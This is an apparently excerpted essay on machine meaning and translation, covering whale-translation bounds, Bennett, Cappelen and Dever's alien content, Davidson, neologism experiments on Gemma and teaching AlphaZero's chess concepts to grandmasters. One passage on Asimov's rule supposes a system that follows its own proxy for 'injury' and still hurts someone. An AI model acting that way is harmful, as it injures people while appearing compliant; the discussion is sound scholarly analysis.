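- there is a measure of how plausible any English text is as something a whale might say, and it never rules out a correct translation.

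The method chooses the candidate translator whose translations are the most plausible when taken together. A language model could measure this plausibility. GPT-3 assigned a probability of about 10⁻²² to a short text about coming back from a reef and seeing turtles there. It assigned about 10⁻²⁵ to a slightly different version that replaced "reef" with "ocean basin" throughout, presumably because turtles don't live that deep. A bad translator can hide one mistake by making others to match, but its translations should become less and less plausible over many texts.

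Their first model of language consists of facts about which animals eat which. The English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (small shrimp-like animals). The Welsh ones are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so the two should match. "Eog" appears with "siarc", so it should mean "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog".

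For random networks of such facts, they prove that the share of sentences the method gets wrong is, with high probability, at most a constant times

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

Here *n* is the number of animals in the English network, *r* is the number of those animals the whales talk about, *d* is the average number of links each of those has in the whales' network, and *m* is the number of whale sentences. The parameter α represents shared background and is 1 if the two networks agree completely about those *r* animals and 0 if they are unrelated.

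More recordings reduce only the second term, because the first comes from ambiguities that listening can't resolve, such as two groups of animals with the same pattern of links. If α halves, the whales' network needs four times as many links per animal to keep the first term the same. A complex language is therefore easier to translate than a simple one, because there are fewer ways to fit it onto English. In the researchers' simulations, with at most ten animals in the English network, larger whale networks gave more accurate translations. The theorem guarantees nothing at that size, since its constants put the bound far above 100%.

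The second model assumes no grammar. It assumes only that both languages exclude the same random fraction α of texts as nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". Suppose a candidate mistranslates a fraction ε of *m* texts. Each mistranslation has a probability α of being nonsense, so the chance that none of them is nonsense is about

(1 − α)^(ε*m*) ≈ e^(−αε*m*).

With *K* candidates, this has to be well below 1/*K* to rule out all the bad ones, so the remaining error is roughly ln *K* / (α*m*). If specifying a candidate takes 1,000 bits and α is 0.1, reducing the error to 1% takes about 700,000 texts, and constant factors raise that number further. The language also has to contain at least that many different texts.

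These results show that the recordings can contain enough information, but not that a computer could find the translation in a reasonable time. The assumption that different texts have different translations is also doubtful for whales. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the mermaid might have to translate some calls as "something about echolocation", and two different calls could easily get that translation. The researchers sketch an extension for such cases.

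*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) applies unsupervised translation to languages that artificial agents develop among themselves. Researchers can control these agents' tasks and see what an agent was looking at when it sent a message, which they can seldom do with whales.

Goldwasser and colleagues aim for a correct translation, while Juba and Sudan require only a useful result. But without feedback, a translator's output can be plausible but wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

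### Whether meaning requires similar feelings

In *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, Bennett (2023) argues that a machine would need something like human feelings and purposes to mean what people mean. He starts from Grice's view that a speaker means something by intending the hearer to recognise an intention, and tries to explain where such intentions come from.

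His basic unit is a task, which consists of situations, the decisions that would be correct in them, and rules that select those decisions. Every task is also a symbol. The situation is a sign, and a rule connects that sign to its effect on whoever perceives it, as the word "pain" is connected to the experience of pain. An organism builds its symbols from its own experience, and the feelings it attaches to them determine its preferences.

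To work out what someone else intends, an organism considers which goals would explain the other's behaviour and picks the one it would itself most prefer. If several are equally good, it picks the least specific. This works only if the two have similar preferences. Bennett therefore requires that they can affect each other, have similar feelings, experiences and preferences, and are reasonably good at learning and choosing. Creatures that meet these conditions and often deal with each other may find that cooperation benefits them more than manipulation, and may develop signals much as Lewis's players do.

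Bennett concludes that language models mean nothing by their outputs, because no feelings drive them. People attribute motives to the models, as they did to the chatbot ELIZA, because humans evolved to look for the intentions behind language. He proposes simulating human feelings and training models to form less specific representations.

The formal definitions make his position clearer, but he assumes that models have no feelings rather than deriving it from them. He also allows that reward functions could simulate feelings, if we set conscious experience aside. Many models have been trained with rewards, so he needs to explain why those rewards don't do this. He also doesn't say how similar two creatures' feelings must be. He cites models' trouble with arithmetic as one sign that they form poor representations, but this was observed in early chatbots and is weak evidence about current ones.

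The requirement of similar feelings also seems too strong for reference. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and when they tell a doctor that they have never been in pain, they are surely talking about pain. The players in Lewis's game do not need similar feelings either. A machine that gets a point for every coin could learn the flags as well as a person who wants the money. Bennett can reply that this is coordination rather than meaning, since neither player has to recognise an intention.

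Bennett's account is more convincing about guessing what another party is trying to do. Juba and Sudan's Bob can avoid such guesses because he has his own goal and can check the results. Someone who can't do this has to rely on what they would want in the other's place. Bennett warns that if an organism's preferences were entirely unlike ours, we might attribute several unrelated intentions to it, or not notice that there was an organism at all.

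## Machine concepts that have no human equivalent

Even a system that people built for their own purposes may sort things in a way that no human word or phrase expresses. Cappelen and Dever call this alien content. Their main example is a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media activity and traffic data. The system identifies one crucial factor and traces it to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure.

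The factor might be an undetected disease, which doctors would only need to name. But it might not fit categories such as disease or violence at all, and then people would struggle to say what sort of thing they were looking for. Similarly, physicists before Einstein perhaps couldn't fully express the concept of mass that physicists use now.

The data-mining system's output at least has a familiar form, since it applies a predicate to things, as SmartCredit does with "high risk", so people can collect examples and look for what they share. Cappelen and Dever's harder case is a map-making system free to redesign its own methods. It might adopt an unfamiliar geometry, mix spatial relations with temporal and political ones, and use symbols that each have meaning only in relation to all the others. Nothing on its maps would then work like a name or a predicate, and people might no longer recognise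 them as maps.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can't make sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable. His target was the claim that different peoples or periods could have entirely different systems of concepts. In outline:

1. Two groups have different systems of concepts only if they can't translate each other's languages.
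2. If a system of concepts fits the world, sentences that use it are true. So a wholly different system would require a language that is true but untranslatable.
3. We have no idea what it is for another language's sentences to be true apart from translating them.
4. So the idea of a wholly different system of concepts makes no sense.

*Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (2011) explains that Davidson also rejected partial failures of translation as evidence of different concepts. To translate anything, an interpreter must assume that the speaker shares many of her beliefs. If a few sentences still don't fit, she can attribute to the speaker either an unfamiliar concept or a familiar one along with some strange beliefs. Similarly, we could say that the data-mining system has a new concept, or that it has our concept of disease and wrongly classes the weather as ill.

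Cappelen and Dever give two replies. First, an interpreter might recognise that a creature is acting intelligently and sorting objects into categories, yet find that none of her own categories sorts them the same way. Second, and more importantly in their view, Davidson's method requires something to interpret, such as beliefs, desires or rational action, and an AI system might have none of these.

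The second reply fits a data-mining program well. It is weaker for language models, since Cappelen and Dever now think these do have beliefs and desires. The first reply may conflict with Davidson less than it seems to. If scientists studied the lifespan factor for years and introduced a word for it, Davidson could say that English had been able to express it all along, because English can grow. Cappelen and Dever need only say that English has no word or phrase for it now.

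*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) rejects a different step in the argument, the inference from there being no untranslatable languages to there being no alternative conceptual schemes. It uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples. If they work, being able to translate a machine's output wouldn't prove that the machine shares our concepts.

### Finding a human stand-in

Bridging is one of two ways Cappelen and Dever propose for dealing with alien content. It means finding a human content that can stand in for the machine's. The stand-in might be similar to the machine's content, as two people's ways of thinking about Aristotle can be similar without being the same. It might also overlap with the machine's content, as a description of a painting captures part of what the painting shows and leaves the rest out.

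When there is no similar or overlapping content, people can look for one that serves the same function. Some philosophers think that "ouch" only expresses pain and is neither true nor false. "I am in pain" reports the pain, so it can be false. The two differ in content, but someone who treats "ouch" as a report will usually respond sensibly. Cappelen and Dever call exchanges of this kind "communication*", with an asterisk because the parties don't share a content.

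To find a human concept that does the same job as a machine's content, people have to know what job that content does. The contents of human thoughts help explain what people do and whether their beliefs are reasonable, but the contents of a data-mining system may play no comparable role. A human concept used as a stand-in can also be good enough for one purpose and bad for another. If doctors took the lifespan factor to be a respiratory infection, they might help most of the patients but never think to test the birds.

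Cappelen and Dever apply the idea to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. A system without our concept of injury can't follow the rule as written. Its engineers could instead look for one of the system's own concepts that depends on facts about human flourishing, and use it to state the rule. They would still have to check the cases where this concept and "injury" differ, because the system could then obey its version of the rule and still hurt someone.

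### Adopting the machine's concept

The other remedy is integration, in which people add the machine's content to their own language. Suppose the data-mining system flashes a red light whenever it detects the lifespan factor, and people introduce the word "gloobish". Cappelen and Dever distinguish two things they could do with it:

- In semantic deference, "gloobish" is short for a description that mentions the system, such as "having whatever property sets off the system's light".
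- In metasemantic deference, "gloobish" means the property itself. People's reliance on the system explains how the word came to have this meaning but isn't part of the meaning.

If engineers retrained the system to flash for left-handed people, left-handed people would become gloobish under semantic deference. Under metasemantic deference, "gloobish" would still apply to whatever was shortening lives.

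Anyone can achieve semantic deference by stipulation, but they gain very little by it. Cappelen and Dever compare it to stipulating that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. A person who knows no Greek could then use the word, but quoting the Greek would do as much.

They see several obstacles to metasemantic deference. Deferring to someone may require respecting them or thinking they know more, but it may not be appropriate to respect a machine, and a machine may not know anything. Even if people can defer to a machine, deference may not transfer meaning from its language to theirs. They might have to join in whatever practice gives the machine's outputs their content. If that practice consists of causal interactions, people could join by interacting with the system for a while. If it consists of conventions of trust and truthfulness, the machine may be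 unable to take part in any convention with them.

The obstacle about respect may be avoidable, at least for reference. Kripke argued that a description can fix what a name refers to without becoming the name's meaning. People could let "gloobish" refer to whatever property makes the light flash, without any attitude to the machine beyond finding it useful. This works only if there is exactly one such property, and a system's behaviour often fits several. People would also be using the word without being able to recognise the property themselves, as Putnam did with "elm", but they would have no experts to rely on.

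Someone who has acquired a machine concept should be able to apply it without the machine. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing this by showing a person new cases and comparing her judgements with the machine's. She could pass by using a different property that matches the machine's concept in every case tested, but the same can happen when people learn ordinary words.

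### Why a pet rock says nothing

Integration is harder to plan if machines' outputs get their content from different facts than human words do. Cappelen and Dever think this is possible because our own language could have worked differently. English speakers judge that a name refers to the person at the start of its history, and they let experts correct them. If they had done neither, an internalist theory would have been right for English. Cappelen and Dever suggest that when GPT-3, an early language model, produces "snow is white", the meaning might depend on how Common Crawl, a web archive used to train it, extracts and stores text.

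An AI system could mean something familiar because of unfamiliar facts, or something alien because of familiar ones. But not just any fact can determine meaning. Without some limit, Alex could claim that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. If Beth objected that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions and belongs to no chain of speakers, Alex could reply that these requirements are for people, and that a rock's meaning depends on where its quartz crystals are.

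Cappelen and Dever answer Alex by comparing content to a recession. A society without money or banks could have a recession if its barter slowed down, because a recession is a slowdown in economic activity. But it couldn't have one merely because everybody needed a haircut. Similarly, if content consists of the conditions under which something is true, whatever gives a rock content has to explain why that content is that it's snowing and not that it's raining, which the position of some crystals doesn't do.

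The suggestion about Common Crawl hasn't passed this test either. The archive's methods help explain which sentences GPT-3 was trained on, but not why "snow is white" should be true if snow is white. What people were writing about seems more likely to explain that.

The test also assumes that the machine's contents have truth conditions, and the map-maker's might not. Cappelen and Dever then ask what contents are for. They imagine a system that guides the world economy. The contents of its outputs are probability distributions over strategies in certain games, and the outputs have these contents because of the simulated games the system plays and the way stock markets react to it. Cappelen and Dever suggest that these are contents if attributing them best explains how to judge the system's work. This condition is demanding because economists could judge the system by unemployment and growth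 without attributing any content to it. The contents would have to explain something more, such as why one of the system's internal steps was a mistake.

### New words for people and models

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and models need new words, or neologisms, for each other's concepts. One reason is that old words encourage false confidence. When OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked the sentiment of a text, they called it the "sentiment neuron". A new name would have reminded everyone that the network's category probably differs from ours.

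Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words might convey any concept, but they compare this to having to describe a house every time instead of using the word "house". A short word also combines with others, as in "houseboat". Their case for new words therefore rests on convenience and doesn't require machine concepts to have content that existing words can't express.

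Their method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that encodes it. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. They tried this with Gemma 2B, a small model from Google:

- For length, they trained a special version of "ensure" on 700 instructions, each with one answer that kept to a requested length and one that didn't. Ordinary Gemma never met the limits in the test, such as 600 to 1,000 words. With the new word it met them much more often.
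- For diversity, they trained a word that asks for an answer unlike the earlier ones. The test was to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within *n* tries with probability 1 − (8/9)ⁿ, which is 69% for ten tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. The new word raised its chances substantially.

In both experiments the model learned a word for a human concept, so the integration ran in the opposite direction from "gloobish". Even this may overstate what the model learned, because Gemma might already have understood "between 600 and 1,000 words" and only needed something to make it comply.

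A third experiment aimed to teach people something about the model. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word for "good" on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they used this word to request "extremely good" answers, Gemma's scores for the results averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" answers. Requests for "extremely not good" answers could produce a refusal, which suggests that Gemma rates refusals low. People learned this by reading the answers. Before reading them, people can understand the word only as "whatever Gemma scores highly", which is semantic deference.

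### Asking a model what a new word means

A model can sometimes describe a new word it has learned. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught a later Gemma model words for seven simple properties of answers, then asked it for definitions and synonyms. To check a definition, they replaced the word with it in the prompt and measured whether the model behaved the same way. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour shown in the training examples.

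| Property of the answers | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked well on average, but a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, helped write them by condensing the original model's answers to twelve questions into one instruction. A description can also score well without being an accurate definition. For example, the one for wrong answers was an instruction to be unhelpful, misspell words and perhaps reply with a random string of characters. Following it produces bad answers, but most people wouldn't define "wrong" that way.

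These descriptions are a form of bridging, since the test looks for an English phrase that has the same effect on the model as the new word. But a phrase can have that effect on a model and not on a person. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, the model offered "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 to 4. A person told that the new word meant "lack" would not expect short answers, so Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

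Most of the concepts in these experiments have ordinary English names because the researchers chose them. The closest to an alien concept was that of an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained a new word for this property, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. Gemma may have learned something about what these answers have in common. People still had only the description "more probable according to Gemini", so their use of the word was again semantic deference.

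### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides the best evidence that people can acquire a machine's concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many of its internal representations corresponded to human chess concepts, although it was never trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for AlphaZero concepts that had no human equivalent.

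AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and some that it rejected, and looked for a direction *v* in its activations such that

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the preferred and rejected continuations. If the preferred plan worked by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Of the directions that met the condition, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave out irrelevant neurons.

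The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts for teachability and novelty. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it and checked whether its play improved in new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. A concept counted as novel if its direction could be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

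Four grandmasters, who had all held world championship titles, first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
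| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four people solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these counts imply at least 0.3 if each concept is treated as one observation. Even with the larger error, the gain is probably not due to chance, but it comes from only four people.

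What the grandmasters learned is less clear. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged them to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think that players of this strength are less prone to it. They compared the student network with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster studied such positions, so the experiment can't separate this explanation from learning the concepts themselves. The scoring may also have hidden some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose another.

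One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that combines improving one's pieces with exploiting weaknesses. In one of the puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to move it immediately. The pawn advance weakens the black king's position enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but what AlphaZero combined it with was new. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what this puzzle shares with the others for the same concept, and that their description of the concept may not capture it. The novelty filter doesn't show whether the concept is alien in Cappelen and Dever's sense, because it compares patterns in games rather than what people can say.

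If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, this is integration, and they achieved it without having words for them. They passed, at least some of the time, the kind of test that shows a person new cases. But without a word for a concept, a grandmaster could teach it to someone else only by showing the puzzles. Coining a word would be easy, and the examples would give it something to refer to besides "whatever AlphaZero does here".

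*AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that models can now explain their moves in English. Such an explanation has to start by relating new concepts to existing words, but teachers introduce new concepts the same way. The same paper cites evidence that human Go players improved after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that no expert expected. The most famous of these was move 37 of the second game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet understood the general concept behind it.
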